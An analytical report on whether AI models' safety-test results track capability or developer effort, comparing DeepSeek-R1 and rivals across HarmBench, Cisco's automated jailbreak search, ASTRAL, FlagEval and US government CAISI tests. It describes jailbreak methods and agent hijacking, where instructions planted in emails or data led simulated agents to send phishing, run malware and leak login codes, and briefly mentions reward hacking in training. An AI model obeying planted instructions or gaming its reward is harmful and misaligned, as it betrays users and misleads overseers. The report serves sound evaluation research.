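# Capable AI models with light safety tuning: do safety scores follow capability or developer priorities?

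## What is being compared, and in what sense is it a natural experiment?

A large language model can do very well at mathematics, programming and science questions and still give harmful answers that equally skilled models refuse to give. The best-known examples are DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, and the early Grok models from Elon Musk's company xAI. These models are old now, but people still cite them in arguments about where a model's safety comes from. Some conclude that skill at hard tasks does not make a model safe by itself. Others go further and conclude that safety depends on how much the developer cares about it. The two conclusions are easy to confuse, but the second needs much more evidence.

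"Capability" here means how well a model does on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks in subjects such as mathematics, coding and science. A "safety score" comes from a test that counts harmful answers, and a higher score means a safer model.

### Where capability and refusals come from

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of general-purpose AI and its risks, divides model development into stages. In the first, the main training stage or "pre-training", developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through the model. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but needs more work to become a usable assistant.

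Developers do this in later training, or "post-training", by showing the model examples of good answers and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may reflect human preferences, or it may come from a program that checks whether a sum is right or a piece of code runs. Safety tuning is the part of later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or to answer them safely. Later training also includes a lot of other work. According to the same survey, capability gains since early 2025 have come increasingly from later training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models bigger. A developer can therefore do a lot of later training and devote very little of it to safety.

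*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a concrete case. The company trained a base model by rewarding correct answers in mathematics, coding and logic. This produced a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. For safety, the company collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe" and trained a separate model on them to score answers. The last round of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and used these scores, along with rewards for helpfulness, only in the final 400. DeepSeek said it kept this phase short because with more steps the model could learn to raise its scores without behaving better, a problem called reward hacking.

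R1 did receive safety tuning, but it came late and may have been light. It is hard to judge how light from the figure of 106,000 prompts without a rival's figure for comparison.

Refusals that a developer trains into a model are a model-level safeguard, stored in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A filter that a company puts around the model to block harmful requests or answers is a system-level safeguard. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI built from several models and other components. The difference matters most for open-weight models such as R1, which anyone can download, because someone who runs only the weights gets the trained refusals but none of the company's filters.

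### How a safety test works

A tester needs a set of harmful requests, a way of putting them to the model, and a judge that labels each answer as harmful or not. The result is the percentage of answers labeled harmful.

Many testers take their requests from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 510 harmful behaviours written for this purpose, 400 of them text-only. The researchers wrote them using the combined acceptable-use policies of four AI companies as a guide. The behaviours cover cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities and a catch-all category of general harm. The researchers tried to exclude requests that people might well make for innocent reasons, because a model that helps with those has not clearly failed.

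The usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR, and lower is safer. Mazeika and colleagues define it for a behaviour *y* as

ASR = (1/*N*) × Σ *c*(*f*(*xᵢ*), *y*)

where *xᵢ* is one of *N* test prompts, *f*(*xᵢ*) is the model's answer, and *c* is the judge's verdict: 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. If a model gives harmful answers to 12 prompts out of 50, its ASR is 24% and its safety score, on the simplest conversion, is 76%.

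HarmBench scores depend heavily on the judge, a language model that agreed with human labels about 93% of the time, so a gap of a few points between two models may be only judging error. The judge's rule for failed attempts matters even more here. If a model tries to write malware and the code doesn't work, the attempt still counts as harmful. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's skill from its safeguards. They could not apply it to copyright requests, where an answer counted only if it reproduced the protected text. On those requests, the largest models had higher attack success rates, which the researchers attributed to smaller models being unable to recite the material.

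Other tests don't make this separation. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, point out that AgentHarm, a test for AI agents that act through software tools, scores how much of a harmful task the agent completes. An agent that tries and fails therefore counts as safe, so a weak model can earn a good score through incompetence. This makes it hard to use such a test to study how capability and safety are related.

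Safety scores also depend on how the tester puts the request. The tester can make a plain harmful request, with no attempt to get round the safeguards, or use a jailbreak, which rewords or frames the request to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse to give. Jailbreaks come in two kinds that should be reported in separate columns. Fixed public jailbreaks are the same for every model and have often been in circulation for a while. Adaptive attacks change in response to the model under test, usually because another program keeps revising the attempt. Mazeika and colleagues ran all of these on the same 200 stand-alone requests. The models date from 2023, so the figures are out of date, but they show how much the scores depend on the type of request.

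| Model | Safety tuning | ASR, plain requests | ASR, fixed public jailbreaks | ASR, one adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | Several rounds of manual attack and repair | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Extensive | 7% | 1.5% | 41.7% |
| Qwen 72B Chat | Training data with annotations for safety concerns | 8.5% | 42.2% | 59% |
| Mistral 7B | No specific measures | 46% | 71.1% | 78% |
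| Zephyr 7B | Tuned for helpfulness, not to avoid harm | 83% | 83.4% | 83% |

GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen look about equally safe on plain requests. Under the public jailbreaks, Qwen gave harmful answers to 42% of requests, while GPT-4 Turbo did better than it had on the plain ones. Mistral 7B's developer took no specific safety measures, according to Mazeika and colleagues, but the model still refused about half of the plain requests, so a model can learn to refuse some requests without deliberate safety tuning.

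The choice of requests can matter as much as the choice of jailbreak. An earlier version of GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 10% of plain stand-alone requests, but 52% of plain requests that came with a paragraph of specific context.

Fixed jailbreaks are a weak test for comparing models because many models withstand the famous ones. Wang and colleagues tried one published template on 22 models, and 11 of them tied for first place by refusing every request. When the researchers averaged over three templates, no model had a perfect score.

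Adaptive attacks have the opposite weakness, because nearly every model fails them to some degree. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when given ten attempts, even though developers were by then combining safeguards in layers. The best-known result for R1, Cisco's 100% attack success rate on 50 HarmBench requests, also came from an adaptive attack, an automated search for jailbreaks. A failure on plain requests would be stronger evidence of missing safety tuning, because well-tuned models rarely fail those.

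Filters complicate the comparison further. Mazeika and colleagues could not directly measure the built-in refusals of Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, because both came through services with filters the researchers could not switch off. Testing R1's bare weights against such a service compares a model alone with a model plus filters. The filtered service may well be safer to use, and the filter is real safety work by the developer, but we can't tell from the result which model has the better safety tuning.

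### Two claims and what each one needs

R1 and Grok are useful for studying safety in general because they are capable models with light safety tuning. In ordinary comparisons, capability tends to rise with effort, meaning the safety work a developer does, such as tuning, filters, and having staff attack the model to find its weak points. The models tested in HarmBench show this pattern fairly well. The strongest came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and had gone through extensive safety training, while several of the small open-weight models had no specific safety measures at all. Llama 2 is an exception, since Meta tuned even its smallest version heavily.

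Money probably explains part of the link. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company with that budget can also pay for a safety team. Capability can also prompt safety work directly. In 2025, three leading developers put stronger safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

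If capable models score well on safety, the cause might be their capability, their developers' safety effort, or both. Effort is a confounder, meaning that it varies with both capability and safety scores and can create a correlation between them. R1 and the early Groks are worth studying because they are capable models with little safety tuning, which helps separate the effect of capability from that of effort.

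The first claim is that capability is enough for a good safety score. It covers every capable model, so one sound counterexample refutes it. For the counterexample to be sound, the model has to match its rivals on the same capability benchmarks, the judge has to be reliable, and the failure can't be one that nearly every model shares. Adaptive attacks alone don't meet the last condition, because plenty of carefully tuned models fail them too, and by the same reasoning safety tuning isn't enough either. The clearest counterexample is a model that answers plain harmful requests that an equally capable rival refuses.

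A clean counterexample does not rule out the weaker claim that capability helps on average, which could be true even if R1 had failed every safety test. Only comparisons across many models can settle that claim, and these also have limits. Wang and colleagues found that models of similar capability differ in safety from one developer to the next, but warned that nothing in this pattern is causal.

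The second claim is that developer priority determines the score. Priority is the developer's choice of how much effort to put into safety, and into which harms. The claim depends on two links, from priority to effort and from effort to the score, and either could be weak. For example, a small company might care a great deal about safety but have only four people to work on it. Supporting the claim would require comparing developers whose effort differs but whose models are similarly capable, then ruling out other differences between them, such as budget, the rush to release, the training method, or the lack of a filter around open weights. Cisco offered one of these rival explanations for R1's result, suggesting that DeepSeek's cost-saving training methods may have compromised the safeguards. That explanation concerns technique and is little evidence of what DeepSeek cared about.

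The comparison also requires a measure of each developer's safety effort that is separate from its model's safety score. If the only evidence that a developer neglected safety is that its model failed a safety test, the claim that neglect causes failure is circular, because no result could contradict it.

### How far these cases are an experiment

In a true experiment, researchers would give copies of one base model different amounts of safety tuning and test them all. R1 and Grok offer at best a natural experiment, a term with a looser and a stricter definition. Craig, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions*, favour the looser one, in which an event or process outside the researcher's control divides a population into groups with different exposure to something. The groups need to be otherwise similar for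 the comparison to work. The political scientist Thad Dunning proposed the stricter one, which *Natural experiments for the evaluation of place-based public health interventions* summarises. Under his definition, the exposure has to be as good as random, and studies where that is implausible count only as quasi-experiments.

John Snow's work on cholera in Victorian London comes close to the strict ideal of a natural experiment. One water company drew from the Thames downstream of the sewage outlets and another drew from upstream, and their pipes ran through the city in a nearly haphazard patchwork. A household's water source therefore had little to do with anything else about the household.

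Developers, by contrast, choose their own effort. *Conceptualising natural and quasi experiments in public health* offers a better parallel, in which a fast-food chain voluntarily prints calorie counts on its menus. If its customers then buy fewer calories, the labels may be the reason, but the people who eat at that chain may also differ from those who eat elsewhere. Similarly, a company that spends little on safety probably differs from one that spends a lot in age, funds, customers and the laws it must follow, and DeepSeek and OpenAI differ in all four.

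The comparison also has no "before" period. When Scotland set a minimum price for alcohol in 2018, evaluators could compare trends in alcohol-related deaths there and in England, both before and after the change. Comparing R1 with another company's model covers only one point in time, and no event changed one developer's safety effort while leaving everything else the same. Craig and colleagues distinguish natural experiments from other observational research by the presence of such an event or process. By that standard, comparing R1 with its rivals is only marginally a natural experiment, even on the loose definition. Comparing versions of the same model from before and after its developer changed the safeguards would come closer.

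These cases may also be unrepresentative because of how they became known. Cisco reasonably chose to test R1 because its performance had made headlines, but the result became famous because it was so bad. Suppose that ten developers release capable models with light safety tuning, and four of the models do badly in outside tests. If the press covers only those four, every lightly tuned model that readers hear about will have a bad score, when the true rate is four in ten. Readers also won't learn how many carefully tuned models did just as badly.

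This hardly matters for the first claim, because a counterexample is just as strong if it was easy to find. It is a serious problem for the second, which depends on how often light safety tuning and bad safety scores occur together. A collection of notorious failures can't show how often that happens. A fairer sample would start from a list of capable models that someone drew up before knowing any of their safety scores.

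## How did DeepSeek-R1 do in outside safety tests?

The usual evidence that R1 was as capable as its rivals is its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition that AI companies use as a benchmark. *DeepSeek-R1* reports scores of 79.8% for R1 and 79.2% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. OpenAI's non-reasoning model GPT-4o scored 9.3%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 16%.

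DeepSeek measured R1's score itself but took o1's scores from official reports because it found OpenAI's service hard to reach from mainland China. Some of the problems may also have been in R1's training data, because the data for its base model ran to July 2024, months after the competition. DeepSeek removed texts that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, but acknowledged that paraphrases could get through. The 2025 competition is a cleaner check because it took place after R1's release. R1 solved 11.3 of the 15 problems on average, and o1 solved 12.

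R1 matched o1 less closely in other subjects. It was slightly ahead on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems (65.9% to 63.4%), and behind on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% to 75.7%). It was far behind on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall (30.1% to 47%). But ordinary users seem to have liked the two about equally. In late January 2025, R1 tied for first with o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from two anonymous models, in rankings adjusted for writing style. The claim that R1 matched o1 is fair for mathematics and programming, but slightly overstated for everything else.

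### The Cisco and Pennsylvania test

The best-known safety test of R1 appeared on 31 January 2025, within two weeks of the model's release. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that Cisco had bought the year before, ran it for less than $50. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench's 400 text behaviours and ran an automated search for jailbreaks against R1 and several rivals. A request counted as a successful attack if the search found a jailbreak for it. Software detected the refusals, and people helped to verify the jailbreaks.

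The 50 test items were harmful requests, and the search supplied the jailbreaks. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, mistakenly described the items themselves as common jailbreak prompts. The team ran the models at "temperature 0". Temperature controls how much chance goes into the choice of each next word, and at 0 the model always picks the likeliest one. This makes a test easier to repeat but has no direct bearing on safety. Cisco called it the most conservative setting, which ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm, but security experts claim* wrongly took to mean that the models would follow their safeguards as strictly as possible.

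The search succeeded against R1 on all 50 requests. The table shows the results for all six models, with counts calculated from the published percentages. The last column is explained below.

| Model | Developer | Successful attacks out of 50 | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 48 | 96% | 86–99.5% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 43 | 86% | 73–94% |
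| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 32 | 64% | 49–77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 18 | 36% | 23–51% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 13 | 26% | 15–40% |

Press accounts disagree about how often attacks on Claude succeeded. ITPro gives 26%, and Capacity gives 36%. The higher figure is almost certainly right. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* puts o1 at 26% and the models other than o1 and R1 between 36% and 96%, so Claude's rate can't be 26%. In ITPro's own breakdown, attacks on Claude succeeded for 87.5% of cybercrime requests and about 26% on average in the other categories, so the overall rate should be above 26%.

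The figures for GPT-4o and Llama are attack success rates. They are easy to misread as the share of attacks blocked, which would make these two models the safest of the six. ITPro reports both figures as success rates, and so does TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims*, although TechRadar attributes the 86% to a "GPT 1.5 Pro", which doesn't exist.

### What 50 requests can show

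Fifty successes out of 50 don't prove that R1 would give way on every harmful request. The usual way to express the doubt is a 95% confidence interval, a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. Suppose that the attack works on a share *p* of all such requests. The chance that it works on 50 in a row is then *p*⁵⁰. This chance falls to 2.5%, the conventional cut-off for one end of the range, when

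*p* = 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 0.93

The true rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 93% to 100%. The same method gives Llama, with 48 successes out of 50, a range of about 86% to 99.5%. Nearly all of the first range falls within Llama's.

A rougher calculation gives the same result. Assuming the team used the same 50 requests for every model, R1 and Llama differ on only two. If the two models were equally easy to break, each of those requests would be as likely to favour R1 as Llama, and both would favour Llama a quarter of the time, so this test can't rank Llama above R1. GPT-4o withstood seven attacks that R1 did not. That would happen by luck less than one time in a hundred, so GPT-4o was probably a little harder to break.

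These ranges account only for the random choice of requests, not for mistakes in judging the answers. They also don't measure how R1 would do against a weaker or stronger attack.

Most people remember the result as the grade in Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an ‘F’ in Safety From Researchers*. Llama and GPT-4o would also have failed on the same scale. CX Today was one of the few outlets to point out that R1 did not do considerably worse than those two.

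Meta and OpenAI are rich companies with experienced safety staff, so their bad results matter for the claim about developer priority. In HarmBench's tests, Meta had tuned Llama 2 well enough that an adaptive attack succeeded only 8% of the time. Cisco's attack succeeded 96% of the time against Llama 3.1, so a large budget and a record of careful tuning were not enough to protect a model from it. That attack was newer and may have been stronger, so the result doesn't prove that Meta's tuning got worse. Half the models in Cisco's test failed on at least 86% of requests, so we can learn little from it about how much safety tuning each of them had.

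The gap between OpenAI's two models is harder to explain by developer priorities. The attack worked on 86% of requests with GPT-4o and 26% with o1-preview. If a company's attitude to safety decided the score, its models should score about the same. OpenAI may have put more safety work into the newer model, o1-preview's training in reasoning may have helped it recognise harmful requests, or a filter may have caught some of the attacks. Cisco's results can't separate these explanations, but anyone who attributes R1's failure only to the kind of company DeepSeek is would also need to explain why OpenAI's two models scored so differently.

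The two reasoning models, R1 and o1-preview, offer the most useful test of the claim that capability is enough to make a model safe. They have the highest and lowest attack success rates in the table, so models with strong reasoning clearly differed widely in resistance. The comparison isn't exact, because o1-preview is an earlier release than the o1 that R1 matched on AIME. The evidence is also limited because it comes from an adaptive attack, not plain requests.

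### Tests that put each request once

Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, came closer to testing plain requests. Their program, ASTRAL, uses a language model to write three harmful requests for every combination of 14 subjects, six writing styles and five kinds of persuasion, for a total of 1,260. It sends each request to the model as written and doesn't revise it after a refusal. A few of the styles, such as role-play, are mild jailbreaks, so not all the requests are strictly plain.

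GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, judged the answers. The researchers reviewed all the answers it marked as unsafe or uncertain but none it marked as safe, so the totals may be too low. They confirmed 151 unsafe answers (12%) from the DeepSeek model and 15 (1.2%) from OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek's unsafe answers were also more clearly unsafe and often more detailed, although the researchers called this judgement subjective. The DeepSeek model did worst on financial and property crime, and better on child abuse, self-harm and sexual content.

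A filter accounts for some of the tenfold gap. OpenAI's service rejected 565 of the requests (44.8%), apparently before they reached o3-mini, and the researchers counted all of these as safe. Of the 695 requests that got through, o3-mini answered 15 (2.2%) unsafely. To match the DeepSeek model's overall unsafe rate, it would have had to answer 136 of the 565 rejected requests (24%) unsafely. That is eleven times its rate on the requests that got through, so the filter probably doesn't explain the whole gap, although it could, since it presumably caught some of the worst requests.

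The older GPT-4 and GPT-4o give a fairer comparison, because the same researchers had tested them on the same 1,260 requests when OpenAI's service did not reject requests in this way. Before any human checking, the judge marked 59 of GPT-4's answers as unsafe, 79 of GPT-4o's and 161 of the DeepSeek model's. GPT-4o is far weaker than R1 at mathematics, and Cisco's attack succeeded against it almost as often as against R1, yet it gave about half as many unsafe answers here as the DeepSeek model did. Only GPT-3.5 seemed to do worse than the DeepSeek model.

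Arrieta and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 because the full model, with 671 billion parameters, was too large for their computers. DeepSeek made this version by distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. DeepSeek started with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned, and trained it on material from R1. It's therefore hard to say which company's safety work the 12% reflects.

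*FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) evaluates R1-0528, an updated R1 that DeepSeek released in May 2025, separately on plain requests and jailbreaks. It uses 120 plain requests, 20 in each of six categories, and 96 jailbreak prompts.

| Model | Harmful answers, plain requests | Harmful answers, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 30% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.8% | 18.8% |
| o3 | 5.8% | 0% |
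| o4-mini | 4.2% | 0% |

On 120 plain requests each, R1-0528 gave 36 harmful answers and o3 gave seven, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to luck. R1-0528's results varied a lot by category, with harmful answers to 75% of the requests in one and to none in another. Filters may again have helped OpenAI's models. Even so, this is more useful evidence than Cisco's result against the claim that capability is enough to make a model safe, because nobody had to attack R1-0528 to get the harmful answers.

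*FlagEval Findings Report* covers the May update of R1. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study, covers the January release and found that it gave harmful answers to "a substantial portion of unsafe prompts". The researchers thought this unsurprising in a model without extensive safety training. R1's greater capability also made it more useful to an attacker, since the researchers could use it to write jailbreaks that worked on R1 itself and on two smaller models from Google and Meta that did have safety training.

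### Why the results run from 0% to 100%

The 12% and 100% failure rates differ partly because Arrieta and colleagues tested the retrained Llama. But the rates would probably have been far apart even with identical models, because they measure different things. The 12% ASTRAL figure is the share of single attempts that worked, while Cisco's 100% is the share of requests for which a search found at least one jailbreak that worked.

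Repeated attempts alone can turn a small number into a large one. Suppose that any one attempt has a 12% chance of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then

1 − 0.88ⁿ

which is 72% after ten attempts and 92% after 20. Real attempts aren't independent. A model that refuses one version of a request is likely to refuse a similar one, which slows the climb, while a search that learns from each refusal speeds it up. Cisco didn't give the number of attempts, so the calculation only illustrates how the two figures could fit together.

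In DeepSeek's own tests, bare R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of plain questions and to 85.9% of the same questions with jailbreaks added. Cisco found similar swings in a more recent test of 15 models. Attack success rates ranged from about 2% to 65% when the attacker sent a single message, and from about 8% to 88% when the attacker continued over several messages. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7%, while three Amazon models did better against several messages than against one.

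Scores also depend on which requests a test uses. DeepSeek blamed R1's poor HarmBench score partly on the copyright requests, because R1 wrote out song lyrics when asked. Many people would consider that less serious than helping with a weapon. ASTRAL's requests draw on news from November 2024, and many of them concern the American election. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports a harmful-answer rate of 30.5% on HarmBench's 400 requests for a much smaller, distilled version of R1 with 7 billion parameters. That is well below Cisco's figure on requests from the same collection, though the models again differ.

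*Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested 12 models on risky questions in 17 categories. R1 gave no harmful answers, although it refused only 67.6% of the questions. The evaluators must therefore have considered its answers to the remaining third or so harmless. If they had counted every answer other than a refusal as a failure, R1's failure rate would have been 32% instead of 0%.

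R1 may also have done well in that study because DeepSeek had a strong reason to work on the harms that Chinese regulators care about. Chinese rules require its chatbot to comply with "core socialist values", and Dyos notes that the chatbot changed the subject when users asked about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. DeepSeek perhaps had less reason to work on the harms in HarmBench, which is based on AI companies' usage policies. If so, R1's scores partly reflect which harms DeepSeek chose to work on, and a single figure for its safety effort would not show this. This is only a guess, since the Chinese study also differs from the others in its language, questions and judging.

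### Cisco's commercial interest

Cisco said the method it used on R1 was similar to the one in AI Defense, a product it sells. Its post on R1 also advised businesses to buy protection for AI systems from outside suppliers, and such protection is easier to sell when models look worse. Cisco also chose the attack, and a stronger attack would produce a more alarming number.

Cisco gains if customers think that every model needs protection, which is more reason to doubt the high rates in general than R1's place in the ranking. Cisco also published poor results for Meta and OpenAI, and it had less to gain from making R1 look worse than the others, although a complete failure by the most talked-about model of the month was good publicity. The test could not support Cisco's suggestion that cheap training methods had damaged R1's safeguards, and ITPro noted that there was no direct evidence for it.

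The academic studies partly address this worry. ASTRAL and *FlagEval Findings Report* used different requests and methods, and both found DeepSeek's models much more likely to give harmful answers than OpenAI's newer ones. Arrieta and colleagues also published their requests and the models' answers, so anyone can check the judging. But they had a connection to OpenAI, because they tested o3-mini before its release as members of the company's early-access safety programme.

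None of these academic studies reproduces the 100% figure. They support the view that R1 was less safe than OpenAI's newer models, but they can't confirm how easily a determined attacker could break it. DeepSeek's own jailbreak result is better evidence of that, because the company published a high number against its own interest.

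## What did the US government's tests find, from DeepSeek to GLM-5.2?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and CAISI published its results on DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. Unlike Cisco, it has no security product to sell, but it works for a government that wants American AI to beat its competitors.

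CAISI tested DeepSeek's original R1, the May update R1-0528, and the newer V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some were public, and others were private benchmarks that CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies. CAISI also tested how well the models resisted jailbreaks and agent hijacking, and how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives.

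### Jailbreaks and hijacked agents

CAISI's jailbreak test combined overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak. R1-0528 answered 94% of them, compared with 8% for the US models. NIST called R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model, so R1 and V3.1 presumably did no better. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the US models. Since 94% is just below the DeepSeek range, the two sets of figures probably measure slightly different things.

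This result is more informative than Cisco's 100%, which came from an adaptive attack. CAISI used a well-known jailbreak that worked on R1-0528 but mostly failed on the US models.

CAISI measured the 94% with a jailbreak, so it isn't R1-0528's failure rate on plain requests. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* reports that a DeepSeek model complied with nearly all malicious requests, but doesn't mention the jailbreak. FlagEval's figures for R1-0528 were 30% on plain requests and about 40% with jailbreaks. CAISI's figure may be so much higher because its jailbreak was more effective, or because the requests and the judging were different.

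Agent hijacking is a different problem from jailbreaking, in which the user is the one trying to cause harm. An AI agent often has to read emails, websites or code from outside, and CAISI defines hijacking as an attack in which someone plants malicious instructions in that material. The user has asked for something ordinary and is usually the victim. A model could be good at refusing harmful requests and still be easy to hijack, because resisting hijacking requires it to tell its user's instructions apart from a stranger's.

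In earlier work, CAISI used AgentDojo, a test from ETH Zurich that gives agents simulated tools in four settings, including an office and a bank. The tester gives the agent a normal task, hides an attacker's instructions in the data, and checks whether the agent carries them out.

In the 2025 evaluation, agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those running on US frontier models to follow the planted instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away login details in the simulation. We can't tell from the ratio how often this happened, because rates of 12% and 1% would give the same ratio as 60% and 5%. Press accounts of the full evaluation give some of the actual rates.

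| Test | DeepSeek model | DeepSeek's rate | US rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests with a common jailbreak | R1-0528 | 94% | 8% (US models together) |
| Hijacking to steal two-factor login codes | R1 | 37% | 4% (US models together) |
| Hijacking to send phishing emails | V3.1 | 48% | 0% (GPT-5) |

The first row comes from NIST, the second from Ticong and the third from Cybernews. The hijacking rates are high enough to matter to anyone who lets an agent read their email, but well below the near-total failure in the jailbreak test. They come from individual attack tasks, so averaging them won't reproduce the 12-fold figure.

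### Capability was not held equal

DeepSeek also trailed in capability. The best US model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark, and the gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity. Ticong reports that GPT-5 solved 74% of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and V3.1 solved 40%. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, the US systems scored 63% to 67% and DeepSeek scored 55%. Cybernews reports much closer results in mathematics and on science questions.

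This weakens the evaluation as evidence against the claim that capability is enough for a good safety score. The US models were both more capable and safer, which is what we would expect if the claim were true. Greater capability could also either improve or worsen a model's hijacking results. A stronger model may be better at noticing that an instruction came from a stranger, but a weaker one may try to obey the attacker and fail to finish the job.

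Two of the US models offer a closer comparison. GPT-5-mini is a small, cheap model that performed about as well as V3.1 across the 13 performance benchmarks, and CAISI relied on that similarity when it compared the two models' costs. The other, gpt-oss, is an open-weight model like R1 but comes from OpenAI.

NIST gives only a combined 8% for the US models under the jailbreak, but that still limits how badly either of these two could have done. Suppose the figure is a simple average of the four US models, and that three of them answered no malicious requests at all. The fourth would then have answered

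4 × 8% = 32%

of the requests. This is the worst possible case for gpt-oss or GPT-5-mini, and it is about a third of R1-0528's rate. If the average covered fewer models, the limit would be lower. If Ticong's range of 5% to 12% refers to individual models, gpt-oss answered at most 12%. All of this assumes that the average included both models, which is likely but not certain.

On that assumption, V3.1 and GPT-5-mini were about equally capable, but GPT-5-mini was far more resistant to a common jailbreak. That is decent evidence that capability alone doesn't make a model resist jailbreaks. The gpt-oss result suggests that publishing a model's weights doesn't by itself make the model answer malicious requests. OpenAI released gpt-oss with refusals that held up at least moderately well, although someone with the weights can still try to remove them.

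CAISI must have tested GPT-5 and Opus 4 through a service, which may have had filters, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release those models' weights. Ticong's claim that CAISI ran all the weights locally therefore can't be true of these two. CAISI probably did run DeepSeek's weights itself, as it did in its 2026 tests. If it also ran gpt-oss locally, then gpt-oss against R1-0528 is the fairest safety comparison in the evaluation, because neither model would have had a filter.

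### The political framing

The Trump administration presented the evaluation as a victory. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI", said it showed that "American AI dominates", and described reliance on foreign AI as "dangerous and shortsighted". The "adversary" label appeared in coverage abroad, including the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a reaction that Chinese models were "easier to subvert".

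CAISI was more modest in its own disclaimer, which, according to Cybernews, described the results as preliminary, limited to specific domains, and not a definitive assessment of any model. The choice of comparisons also reflects the framing. For example, the claim that DeepSeek cost more to use came from comparing V3.1, a huge model, with only GPT-5-mini.

A political motive doesn't explain a gap between 94% and 8%, though it is a good reason to distrust the headlines. Academic testers had already found DeepSeek's models more likely than OpenAI's newer ones to give harmful answers. CAISI has since published results that suit the administration less well. In May 2026 it found that DeepSeek's newest model was cheaper to run than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks. In July it reported that another Chinese model had withstood every public hijacking attack CAISI tried.

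### How CAISI puts capability on one scale

CAISI now rates models on a single capability scale, which makes it easier to find pairs of models that are about equally capable. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where testers use students' answers to estimate both how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

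Each model has a capability *θ* (theta) and each task has a difficulty *δ* (delta). The chance that the model solves the task is

*p* = σ(*θ* − *δ*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises towards 100% as the model gets more capable and falls towards 0% as the task gets harder. CAISI uses software to find the values of *θ* and *δ* that best fit all the results together.

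The formula has a convenient consequence for comparing two models. The odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*), which works out as e raised to the power (*θ* − *δ*). When we divide one model's odds by another's on the same task, the difficulty cancels out:

odds of model A / odds of model B = e^(*θ*_A − *θ*_B)

The gap between two models, measured in odds of solving a task, is therefore supposed to be the same on easy and hard tasks. CAISI converts capabilities into points like chess Elo ratings, so a 400-point lead means ten times the odds.

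In May, CAISI (2026) used this scale to rate DeepSeek's recently released open-weight model, V4 Pro. It scored 800 points, compared with 749 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, 999 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro means it has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, since 10^(460/400) ≈ 14. GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, and about 61% of the time on one that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time.

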